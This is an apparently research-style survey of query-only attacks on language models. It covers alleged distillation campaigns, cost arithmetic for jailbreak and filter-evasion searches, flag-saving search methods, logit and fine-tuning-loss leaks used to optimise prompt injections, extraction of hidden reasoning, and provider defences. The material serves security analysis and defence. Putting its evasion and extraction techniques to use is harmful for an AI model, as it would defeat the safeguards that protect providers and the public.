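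Anthropic reported a larger campaign in June. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, the company told US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. Each account averaged about 1,150 exchanges, or 26 a day.

OpenAI described a different pattern in September. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users over two days in July, an average of only four per user. The operators wanted the model's hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but wasn't sure that all of it was connected.

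These campaigns used far more queries than the attacks on safeguards. Anthropic's 16 million exchanges are 20 times the number of queries in the larger of AISI's two classifier attacks. But a distiller can use almost every answer, while nearly all of AISI's effort went into finding one narrow gap in a filter.

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the broadest accusation on September 8 in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026). They accuse Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens across millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and say DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because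 it excludes the cost of the distilled data. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, notes how specifically the advisory identifies the models each company targeted.

Some of those details are inconsistent. The advisory dates DeepSeek's distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of teacher models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publicly released. These may be drafting errors and don't show that the main accusation is false, but they make the details harder to rely on.

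### Replies and public evidence

Сизов (2026), in *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології*, wrote on July 20 that the Chinese companies accused by Anthropic and OpenAI had not yet responded. Moonshot responded the next day, after its Kimi K3 model had drawn worldwide attention. 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited the company's own architecture. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who had criticized K3's release, also accepted that distillation couldn't account for the model's performance.

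A White House adviser then accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5. Moonshot employee Randy Xian pointed out that Fable 5 had become public on July 1 and K3 had launched on July 15. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes him joking about training a frontier model in 15 days. The dates make it very unlikely that Fable 5 shaped most of K3's training, but they don't rule out a final round of fine-tuning on its answers or earlier training on older Claude models, which the advisory also lists.

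The amounts of data support a similar reading. If each of the 3.4 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to Moonshot contained 10,000 tokens, a generous guess, the total would be 34 billion tokens. Huang spoke of training on 20 trillion, about 600 times as many. The exchanges are too few to replace the data that gives a model its general knowledge, but they could matter a great deal in fine-tuning, where small amounts of data can change behavior sharply. Both sides may therefore be partly right about where K3's abilities came from.

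China's Commerce Ministry called the September advisory groundless and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. The ministry had said in July that many US companies distill Chinese models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent US developers building products on Chinese open models, but this comparison is weaker because the Chinese companies had released those models for others to build on.

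Few people dispute that distillation is standard practice. Anthropic and the US agencies both call it legitimate, and AI companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called it essential in a July letter co-signed by Meta, Microsoft and others, and urged policymakers not to confuse it with unauthorized data collection. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* reports that OpenAI accepts some uses but forbids customers to build imitations of its frontier models. The disagreement is about permission. Anthropic's clearest complaint is about fake accounts and broken terms of service, and it would still stand even if training on the outputs were lawful.

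It is unsettled whether distillation is lawful. Several AI experts quoted by Shen argued that it isn't intellectual property theft because nobody holds copyright in a model's output. A compliance specialist told Caixin Global that neither US nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation, and that US companies had therefore chosen lobbying over lawsuits. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that Anthropic met little sympathy in February, partly because it had paid $1.5 billion to settle a case over books it allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries.

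Outsiders can check very little of the evidence. Anthropic says it identified the three companies from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It also says some metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but it has published no logs. Johnson says OpenAI gave no technical evidence for its attribution to Moonshot, and Chen and Li make the same complaint about the agencies' advisory. These organizations have a plausible reason for secrecy, since the details would help distillers hide, but they also have commercial or political reasons to make the accusations.

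The best public evidence comes from Chinese developers' own documents. Reuters reviewed more than 80 academic papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). Another Reuters review in November found developers training smaller models the same way, but News Made Clear's *Chinese developers use US AI models to train domestic systems, Reuters reports* (2026) cautions that nobody knows how common this is or how much it affects the race between the US and China.

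The practice exists and the exchange counts are plausible, but the counts don't show how much the student models gained. To measure that, someone would have to train the same student with and without the teacher's answers and compare the results. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes an April White House memo that acknowledges the copies don't match the originals' full capabilities.

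### Safeguards that judge each answer alone

In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained open models on harmless-looking outputs of a safeguarded model. In a controlled experiment in one hazardous domain, this closed about 40% of the capability gap between an open model and an unrestricted frontier model.

This is a problem for any filter that looks at one answer at a time. Such a filter may correctly judge every answer harmless, because the harm comes from training on the collection, which happens later on a computer the provider can't see. In that case, greater accuracy wouldn't help, and a stricter filter would block answers that students and professionals need. The provider would have no good way to tell which of those answers mattered.

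A distiller also doesn't have to trigger the filter repeatedly to learn what it blocks, because harmless-looking requests are far from anything it would flag. No single exchange contains evidence of distillation, so the provider would have to vet customers and monitor accounts for patterns across many requests.

Filters are still worth having. Kaunismaa and colleagues conclude that current safeguards reduce the danger without eliminating it, and a filter also stops people who want a harmful answer directly and have neither the skill nor the hardware to train a model. But given this result, developers should test what other models can learn from their model's safe answers, as well as whether it gives dangerous ones.

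## What does a query-only attack cost in money, time and flagged requests?

Published attacks on language models have taken between about five and 800,000 queries, and the distillation campaigns that Anthropic described took millions. To work out the cost from the number of queries, an attacker also has to know the price per query, how many queries the provider accepts per minute, and how many flagged requests it tolerates before closing an account.

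### A simple cost model

For an attack that takes N queries:

| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Money | N × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) |
| Time | N ÷ queries accepted per minute |
| Flags | N × share of queries that the provider flags |
| Accounts | Flags ÷ k, rounded up, if the provider closes an account after k flags |

The time formula gives a minimum, because in many searches the attacker has to read one round of answers before writing the next round of queries. If each round takes ten seconds, 500 rounds take at least 83 minutes, no matter how high the rate limit is.

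Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, combine money and flags in one formula:

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Here c₀ is the base cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. If a replacement account costs a dollars and survives k flags, each flag costs a/k dollars. They argue that c_flagged is usually much larger than c₀ when a real service uses a filter, and that counting only total queries is the wrong way to measure an attack's cost.

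The base cost of an attack is easy to calculate when an API charges per query. According to *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), commercial image classifiers typically charged $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries, and one score-based attack on a small undefended classifier took about 900 queries, which would cost about a dollar at those prices. Language models charge by the token. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists output tokens at five times the price of input tokens for current Claude models, so the bill depends largely on the length of the answers.

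### Published query counts

The table collects counts from several kinds of attack, along with prompt optimization and distillation. GCG, the white-box attack, is there for reference.

| Feedback | Goal | Study | Target | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Jailbreak | Zou and colleagues, 2023 | Vicuna | 256,000 loss evaluations in a full run |
| Scores | Fool an image classifier | *Stateful Defenses*, 2023 | CIFAR-10 classifier | About 900 |
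| Scores, with a surrogate | Produce an exact string | Hayase and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 79.6% success within 10 cents per string |
| Text-only | Jailbreak | Chao and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 | 121 per success, including failed searches |
| Text-only | Jailbreak | Mehrotra and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 | 28.8 on average, 90% success |
| Text-only | Jailbreak | Jawad and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4o mini | 30,000 allowed, 44% success |
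| Text-only, comparisons | Jailbreak | Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.3 on average, 40% success |
| Text-only | Jailbreak | Chen and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-4o | 25 allowed, 84% success |
| Decision-only | Fool an image classifier | Debenedetti and colleagues, 2023 | ResNet-50 | 328 to 9,731, depending on the attack |
| Decision-only | Get past a filter | AISI, 2026 | Two deployed classifier systems | 660,000 and 800,000 |
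| Logits | Tune a soft prompt | Sun and colleagues, 2022 | RoBERTa-large | 8,000 calls |
| Text-only | Improve a system prompt | Agrawal and colleagues, 2025 | Qwen3 8B | 1,839 to 7,051 rollouts |
| Text-only | Distillation | Anthropic, 2026 | Claude | 150,000 to 13 million exchanges per company |

Ranking these attacks by their query counts would be a mistake, because even the jailbreak studies define success differently. Jawad and colleagues accepted a suffix that worked in one trial out of five, while Hayase and colleagues required an exact string. Most of the text-only jailbreak searches also start again for every harmful request. The attacks that AISI found worked on questions not used in the search, so an attacker would need to run the search only once. Spread over 1,000 later questions, 660,000 queries come to 660 per question.

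The choice of judge changes the results too. In *Jailbreaking the Matrix*, Pramanik, Jha and colleagues (2026) had both GPT-4o and GPT-5 grade nine attacks on Llama-2-7B. On one standard set of harmful requests, success rates were 5.0 to 6.4 percentage points lower with GPT-5 as the judge.

Starting points and defenses can matter much more than that. Hayase and colleagues' search almost always failed when it began from random tokens. One of the two systems AISI attacked had previously withstood more than 3,700 hours of human testing, with only one fully successful attack. A count from an attack on that system isn't comparable with one from an attack on GPT-4 in 2023.

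A query isn't a fixed amount of work, either. Each of Sun and colleagues' 8,000 calls carried an entire training set. Pramanik and colleagues list AutoDAN, the genetic attack, at about 13 queries per prompt, but Hayase and colleagues found that with default settings it used as many queries as 128 rounds of their own search, each of which tests many candidates. The two groups evidently counted different things. Chen and colleagues' limit of 25 covers only requests to the target, not the work done by a second model on the attacker's own computer.

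None of the counts include the research needed to develop the attack. AISI's queries cost a few hundred dollars per system, but developing the attack took months. A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. Four weeks of work at an assumed $100 an hour would cost $16,000, almost 50 times the $330 cost of the more expensive of the two searches.

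### Three budgets at current prices

Suppose each query uses 500 input and 500 output tokens. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic charged $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for Claude Haiku 5.5, $4 and $20 for Claude Opus 5.5, and $8 and $40 for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists its newest top model at the same prices as Fable. One query therefore costs 0.03 cents on Haiku, 1.2 cents on Opus, and 2.4 cents on Fable or OpenAI's top model.

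The table applies these prices to a short text-only attack, a long search starting from meaningless tokens, and a search the same length as AISI's shorter one. The token counts, query rates, share of flagged requests and number of flags per account are illustrative assumptions.

| | 50 queries | 10,000 queries | 660,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.5 cents | $3 | $198 |
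| Cost on Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.60 | $120 | $7,920 |
| Cost on either top model | $1.20 | $240 | $15,840 |
| Time at 50 queries a minute | 1 minute | 3.3 hours | 9.2 days |
| Time at 1,000 queries a minute | 3 seconds | 10 minutes | 11 hours |
| Flags, if the provider flags half | 25 | 5,000 | 330,000 |
| Accounts, if each closes after 10 flags | 3 | 500 | 33,000 |

A 50-query attack takes little money or time, and 10,000 queries cost less than many software subscriptions. The cost depends heavily on answer length. Providers bill reasoning as output, so a model that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer would make the Opus figures about nine times as high. AISI's search, by contrast, cost only a twentieth of a cent per query. An attacker who only needs to know whether a filter blocked a request doesn't benefit from a long answer, so the $7,920 in the table is probably far too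 high for that kind of search.

Dollar figures also go out of date faster than query counts. Claude Opus 4.1 costs $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, nearly four times as much as Opus 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model at $10 and $50, a quarter more than OpenAI's newest model.

Fifty queries a minute is slow by current standards. A customer on the lowest standard tier in Anthropic's *Rate limits* can send 4,000 requests a minute to Opus 5.5, though new customers may start with lower limits. The tier also caps output at 400,000 tokens a minute, or 800 answers of 500 tokens each, so 660,000 queries would take nearly 14 hours. The lowest paid tier in OpenAI's *Rate limits* allows 5,000 requests and one million tokens a minute for its larger models. At 1,000 tokens per query, that is 1,000 queries a minute, so the same 660,000 queries would take 11 hours.

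Monthly spending caps can slow an attacker down much more. Anthropic caps its lowest standard tier at $500 a month, so one account would take 16 months to run up a bill of $7,920. The next tier's $1,000 cap would cut this to eight months, and the third tier's $200,000 cap would hardly matter. OpenAI also starts paying customers at $500 a month, but raises the cap to $200,000 once an organization has bought $500 of credit in total. Customers can therefore move past the lowest caps after paying for a while.

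Flags add the most to the cost in the third case. If the provider flags half of all requests and closes an account after ten flags, each account lasts for about 20 requests. OpenAI's lowest paid tier requires a $5 credit purchase, so opening 33,000 accounts would cost $165,000 if the unused credit were lost. That is more than ten times the $15,840 bill for the queries.

The estimate of 33,000 accounts depends heavily on its assumptions. The attacker would need 3,300 accounts if the provider flagged only 5% of requests, and 330,000 if it closed accounts at the first flag. A large organization could use 33,000 accounts, since Anthropic has accused distillers of using about 24,000.

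At 1.2 cents each, the 16 million distillation exchanges that Anthropic alleged in February would cost $192,000. A distiller can write most prompts in advance and wait for the answers, so Anthropic's 50% discount on batch requests could cut that to as little as $96,000. The real exchanges may have been much longer than 1,000 tokens, which would raise the total. A filter that checks requests one at a time adds little to a distiller's costs because each request looks harmless.

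### Attacks that save flags instead of queries

The assumption that the provider flags half of all requests comes from research on images. Debenedetti and colleagues ran five decision-only attacks on an image classifier and counted a query as flagged if the classifier put it in the category the attacker was trying to escape. HopSkipJump needed 1,752 queries for a typical image, 54% of which were flagged. The Boundary Attack needed 4,555, with 84% flagged. RayS, tested with a different limit on how much the image could change, needed 328, with 74% flagged.

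Much of this comes from the repeated halving that most of these attacks use to find the boundary. Debenedetti and colleagues compare the problem to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. Halving is fastest when there are plenty of eggs, but the safe method with only one is to start at the bottom and go up a floor at a time.

Suppose the attacker divides the path into 1,000 steps and the boundary is equally likely to be at any of them. The averages are roughly as follows.

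| Search method | Queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated halving | 10 | 5 |
| Large steps of 32, then single steps | 32 | 2 |
| Single steps from the unflagged side | 500 | 1 |

Under the cost formula, the two-stage search becomes cheaper than halving once a flag costs more than about 7 times as much as a query, and single steps become the cheapest method at about 470 times. If a $5 account survives ten flags, each flag costs 50 cents. That is about 21 times the 2.4-cent price of a query, so the two-stage search would be cheapest. If queries cost 0.05 cents, as AISI's did, a flag would cost 1,000 times as much as a query, and single steps would be cheapest.

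The classifier also flags about half of the random points that HopSkipJump tests to choose a direction. Debenedetti and colleagues instead measured the distance to the boundary in each random direction, which a single-step search can do with only one flagged query per direction. In theory, this reduces the number of flagged queries by a factor on the order of d², where d is the number of values in the image.

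Debenedetti and colleagues measured far smaller savings. Across all their attacks, flagged queries fell by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The new version of RayS needed less than half as many flagged queries as the original and two to three times as many unflagged ones, which is worthwhile if flags are expensive. The new version of HopSkipJump saved at most 45% of its flags but needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries. The researchers estimate that this is worthwhile only if a flag costs about 1,000 times as much as an ordinary query.

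They also tested RayS on a commercial detector of adult images. The original version needed 172 flagged queries to reach a given size of change, and the new version needed 79. If each account allowed ten flags, the attacker would need eight accounts instead of 18. However, the changes to the images were noticeable, and the detector didn't penalize flagged queries because its customers are expected to send it adult images. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender, in which case halving the number may not help the attacker much.

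An attack that minimizes only flagged queries can also run into limits on how many queries each account can make. Salmani and colleagues give the example of X, the social network, where they say an account can make 2,400 posts a day and loses access after about five to ten violations. An ordinary attack would lose its account after about 20 posts. The flag-saving version of HopSkipJump can make a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. Those 100 flags would use up ten accounts, but the million posts would require about 400 if the attacker opened a new account whenever one reached its daily limit.

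The method takes the cost ratio as an input. If a flagged query costs c times as much as an unflagged one, the search tests a point 1/(c + 1) of the way from the unflagged end of the interval instead of the middle. With c = 1 this is ordinary halving, and as c grows the search approaches checking points one by one from the unflagged end. At c = 1,000, halving cost about 2.5 times as much as this search. To estimate a direction, the method tests random points around a center slightly inside the unflagged region, so fewer points get flagged, and gives the flagged ones more weight to compensate. In some settings the full method improved on earlier attacks by up to 40%.

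These search techniques don't carry over directly to text, but the cost formula does. However, jailbreak studies rarely report how many requests the provider flagged, so readers can't tell whether a 25-query attack would use up one account or several.

### How much does extra spending help?

Howe and colleagues found that the odds of a successful attack grow as a power of the computation spent. If we count queries instead of computation, the results of QROA, the text-only attack by Jawad and colleagues, between 5,000 and 30,000 queries give exponents of about 0.99 on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.51 on GPT-4o mini and 0.28 on Llama-2-7B. At these rates, doubling the number of queries would roughly double the odds of success on GPT-3.5 Turbo but raise them by only about a fifth on Llama-2-7B. These are rough estimates from two points on each curve, but they suggest that a larger budget helps least against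 the models that are already hardest to attack.

Better methods can reduce spending. Chen and colleagues report reaching a 90% success rate with over 70% fewer queries than competing attacks. Pramanik and colleagues warn that such savings can be misleading if each query involves more computation. Their own attack, which needs the model's weights, averages about two queries per prompt, compared with 7 to 18 for the alternatives they tested, but it runs the model many extra times between queries. They therefore propose measuring total computation as an equivalent number of ordinary model runs. Given equal computation, their attack still did better than a simple method that samples repeated answers.

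In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to cover every field tested, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

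The most expensive models to attack therefore cost at least 240 times as much as the cheapest, although all four were on the market at the same time. In the Vicuna experiment, attackers without gradients needed only about 1.5 times as many queries as attackers with them. A developer's investment in safeguards can evidently raise the cost of an attack far more than withholding gradients does. The $14,000 figure is a lower limit for one set of tools, and FAR.AI assumed an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert who learned from earlier attempts found about ten times as many jailbreaks.

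## Does hiding probabilities and reasoning stop optimization?

A provider can make a search take more queries without changing the model, by returning less information with each answer. The simplest step is to stop reporting logprobs. How many more queries an attacker then needs depends on how small a difference they need to detect.

Suppose two versions of a prompt get the answer "yes" 50% and 51% of the time, and an attacker wants to know which gets it more often. If the API returns the probability of "yes", one query for each version is enough. If it returns only the word, the attacker has to count answers. A yes-or-no answer near 50% has a variance of 0.25, so after n answers to each version, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.5/n). Setting twice that error equal to the difference of 0.01 gives n = 20,000. The comparison then takes 40,000 queries instead of two, which costs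 $480 at the earlier estimate of 1.2 cents per query for Claude Opus 5.5.

Detecting a gap of 5 percentage points takes only about 800 answers per version, but smaller gaps take more. Hiding logprobs therefore hurts the attacker most late in a search, when each improvement is small. It hurts much less when the attacker can measure progress another way, such as with the comparisons that Zhang and colleagues got from the target itself.

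### How hidden probabilities leaked back

OpenAI restricted its logprobs in stages. Until September 2023, users could get logprobs for text they had supplied themselves, so an attacker could submit a prompt with the target string attached and get the string's loss from one response. OpenAI then limited logprobs to tokens the model generated and a few likely alternatives. Users could still get an unlikely token into that list by giving it a large logit bias, then correct its logprob for the known bias. In March 2024, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the logprobs it reported.

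An API that returns no numbers can still reveal the gap between two logits if the user controls the bias. In the cat example, the logit of "sofa" is 1.61 below that of "mat". At temperature zero, a bias on "sofa" smaller than 1.61 leaves "mat" as the output, and a larger one changes it to "sofa". Each query shows whether the gap is above or below the bias the user chose, so the user can halve the remaining range every time. If the range starts at 100, finding the gap to precision e takes about log₂(100/e) queries, or 27 for a precision of one millionth.

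Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, credit this approach to Morris and colleagues. They estimate that it would take 800,000 calls to recover the probabilities of all 100,000 tokens in a vocabulary, compared with 20,000 if the API returned five logprobs per call. The 800,000 figure is based on only eight calls per token, which matches a base-10 logarithm. At 27 calls per token, the total would be about 2.7 million.

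Both examples use one-bit answers, but 27 answers are enough to find one number to six decimal places, while 40,000 barely separate 50% from 51%. The method that uses the bias needs far fewer because the user picks the threshold and the answers aren't random. A provider that wants to hide a value therefore has to restrict the user's controls as well as the model's outputs, as Anthropic's compatibility layer does for recent Claude models.

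Providers differ in how many logprobs they return. OpenAI still returns up to 20 per position on some models. At the time of the survey in *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025), Cohere and GooseAI returned logprobs for the entire vocabulary. Google's Gemini API returned none, but Google's business service, Vertex AI, returned an average logprob for each of the top eight responses.

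*What do your logits know?* (2026) tested whether a model's logits contain details that the user's question didn't ask about. The 20 highest logits were enough to predict many of these details better than chance, with as few as 100 training examples. This matters more for privacy than for prompt search, but it suggests that limiting an API to the top 20 logits hides less than it seems to.

### What logprobs revealed about the weights

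Logprobs also gave away part of the model itself. Just before its output, a language model holds a list of d numbers, called h, that summarizes the text so far. It multiplies h by a matrix W to get one logit for each of the v tokens in its vocabulary:

z = Wh

Since v is much larger than d, the logits can't vary independently. In a toy model with d = 1, three tokens and W = (2, 1, −1), every set of logits is a multiple of W, such as (4, 2, −2) or (6, 3, −3). Someone who knows their ratios and sees one logit can calculate the other two.

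In a real model, d independent sets of logits are enough to describe every other set the model can produce. Finlayson and colleagues used this to find d. They collected outputs for different prompts until new ones became combinations of the old ones, and estimated that d was about 4,096 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They put the cost at under $1,000. (An API returns probabilities instead of logits, but a simple transformation preserves the pattern.)

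Carlini, Paleka and colleagues published a very similar attack at about the same time in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). For less than $20, they recovered the whole final layer of two of OpenAI's older, smaller models, up to a change of coordinates.

The final layer is only a small part of a large model, and an attacker can't compute the gradient of a prompt from it, but it does let them get scores with fewer calls. Once someone has mapped the model's possible outputs, they need to read only d token probabilities to work out all v. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this reduces the calls needed for a full distribution from 20,000 to 800. The mapping itself takes tens of millions of calls, even with logprobs, but several users can share one map.

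Finlayson and colleagues saw the leak as partly useful. The pattern of possible outputs works as a signature that customers can use to check which model an API is running and to detect unannounced updates. A provider that closes the leak also takes this check away from outside auditors.

### The loss that a fine-tuning service reported

Removing logprobs from the ordinary API doesn't help if another service for the same model reveals similar numbers. Labunets and colleagues found that Google showed customers who fine-tuned a Gemini model the training loss at each step, which developers use to see whether training is working. If a training job barely changes the weights, the loss it reports describes the original model and can guide a gradient-free prompt search.

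The signal was imperfect. Experiments by Labunets and colleagues suggested that the reported loss had the form

reported loss = K(x) + L(x, y)

where L is the ordinary loss for output y and K is an unknown term that depends on the prompt x. Because K changes whenever the attacker changes the prompt, it acts as noise. With a long target output, L is large enough for K to hardly matter. With a short one, the candidate with the lowest reported loss wasn't always the best, but it was usually among the best few.

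The experiment tested the search on 40 indirect prompt injections. For each one, the search adjusted 40 tokens around the injected instruction. An attempt counted as a success only if the model followed the instruction without mentioning anything odd. The control experiment ran the same search with random numbers in place of the loss.

| Target | Original injection | Search with random numbers | Search with the reported loss |
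|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |

The control, a random search, accounted for nearly half of the improvement. Each search produced 45 versions of an injection and kept the one that worked best, so even random changes had many chances to help. Guiding the search with the loss added about 21 percentage points on each model. It added much less when Labunets and colleagues tried the finished injections on the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash. There, injections from the random search succeeded 82.5% to 90% of the time, and those guided by the loss succeeded 86.5% to 90.5% of the time.

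Each injection used 90 fine-tuning requests to score about 90,000 candidates. Fine-tuning Gemini was free at the time, so all the experiments cost less than $10, but a single injection took about 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Labunets and colleagues told Google about the problem in November 2024. In early April 2025, Google raised the minimum learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, so that a fine-tuning job could no longer leave the model almost unchanged. It also required batches of at least four examples, so that the reported losses no longer matched individual inputs. OpenAI had begun enforcing a higher minimum learning rate around January but didn't explain why.

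These limits also affect honest customers, since a low learning rate often makes training more stable. Labunets and colleagues doubt that a provider can solve the problem by removing controls, because developers need much of the same information as attackers. A provider can avoid this conflict by withdrawing the service, as OpenAI is doing for its self-serve customers, but those customers then lose fine-tuning.

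### Rounding, noise and length limits

Instead of removing scores, a provider could blur them. Suppose it adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every score, and an attacker wants to detect a difference of δ between two prompts at two standard errors. The number of readings needed for each prompt is

n = 8σ² / δ²

A yes-or-no answer near 50% fits the same formula with σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, which again gives 20,000.

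Suppose a provider adds noise with σ = 0.5 to each reported logprob. A token with a true probability of 0.50 would typically be reported as anything from 0.30 to 0.82, which would ruin the score for a customer using it to judge the model's confidence. An attacker comparing prompts whose scores differ by 3, as in the GPT-3.5 search by Hayase and colleagues, would still need only one reading of each. Differences of 0.1 would take 200 readings. The noise would therefore harm honest customers from the first query but slow an attacker mainly near the end of a search, when score differences are small.

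A provider could prevent averaging by giving the same prompt the same error every time. Repeating a query would then not reveal small differences, though large ones would remain visible. Honest users couldn't average the error away either.

Rounding does less harm to honest users but offers less protection. If an API rounds each logprob to the nearest 0.1, the reported probabilities are off by at most about 5%. When an attacker adds up the logprobs of a 20-token target to get its loss, the rounding errors partly cancel, and the total is typically off by about 0.13, which is small compared with a loss difference of 3. Rounding to whole numbers would raise the error to about 1.3, but customers could no longer tell a probability of 0.50 from one of 0.30. Rounding works best when the attacker is targeting a single token, because many small improvements to its logprob produce no visible change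 and the search has to find larger ones.

Some APIs already give slightly different scores for identical requests, probably because they run copies of a model on different hardware. Finlayson and colleagues saw this at OpenAI and worked out how to tell the copies apart. They estimated that recovering a full distribution would take 133,000 calls with four copies, up from 25,000. The increase is noticeable, but a provider couldn't rely on it as a defense.

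Length limits mostly affect kinds of misuse other than prompt optimization. Labunets and colleagues kept 97% of their injections under 100 tokens, so an input limit strict enough to block them would also block an ordinary email. A prompt search often needs only the first words of an answer, or just whether a filter blocked it. Limiting the length of answers would do more to slow distillation, where long answers make better training data, but it would also stop customers from getting a full report or program.

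### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also hide the reasoning that many newer models write before they answer. Users see a summary, and where the API returns the full text, it is in a protected form they can't read. The full text can contain information that the answer leaves out, such as failed approaches and the reasons for rejecting them, so it is valuable for training a student model. It would also help with prompt optimization. GEPA, for example, uses a model's reasoning to improve prompts, and an attacker could use it to find out why a request failed.

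The reasoning text has been hard to keep secret because the model must be able to read it when a conversation continues. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, describes how the operators of the July campaign got the company's models to reproduce protected reasoning in readable form, without breaking its encryption or getting into its databases. Johnson reports that the activity began at a low level on July 1 and the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August. The company has fixed it, but says other developers' models had the same flaw.

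OpenAI followed this on November 20 with a broader report, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which describes defenses that combine training the model, checking individual requests and responses, and looking for coordinated campaigns. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) reports OpenAI's internal tests, in which six AI attackers saw only what an outside user sees and adjusted their approach after each response. Attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original defenses and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For reasoning about the current question, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

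The model and its defenses both changed between the two tests, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. Automated attackers can also miss weaknesses that people find, as they did in the competition that Nasr and colleagues describe.

Keeping an attacker's success rate low protects more against distillation than against jailbreaks, because someone looking for one forbidden answer needs to succeed only once, while a distiller needs large amounts of text. OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts at the July campaign's peak but hasn't said how many worked. That many prompts would yield about 8,600 pieces of reasoning at a 54% success rate, and 32 at 0.2%.

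### How much a student loses without it

Hiding a model's reasoning protects its abilities from being copied only if summaries are a poor substitute for the full reasoning. OpenAI tested this by training two copies of one student model on coding and defensive cybersecurity tasks completed by a teacher about as capable as GPT-6 Astra. One copy saw the teacher's full reasoning and the other saw only the summaries available to users, then both got a small amount of reinforcement learning. The table gives their scores in percent on two cybersecurity tests, as reported by 日本時事新聞. The reasoning allowance is the amount of text the student could write while working on a problem.

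| Test | Stage | Reasoning allowance | Taught from summaries | Taught from full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | Largest | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After | Largest | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| ExploitBench | After | About 16,000 tokens | 18.0 | 13.6 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | Largest | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | Largest | 30.6 | 38.4 |

The student model trained on full reasoning did better on both tests with the largest allowance, about 520,000 tokens, but worse on ExploitBench with a small one. OpenAI concluded that protecting the reasoning limits how much ability a copy can acquire, and said it would repeat the experiment with other students and training methods.

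The table also shows that a distiller can make up for much of what the summaries leave out. On SEC-bench Pro, the student taught from summaries scored almost nothing before reinforcement learning. Afterward, it scored more than double the other student's starting score. The remaining gap was about 8 points on that test and 10 on ExploitBench.

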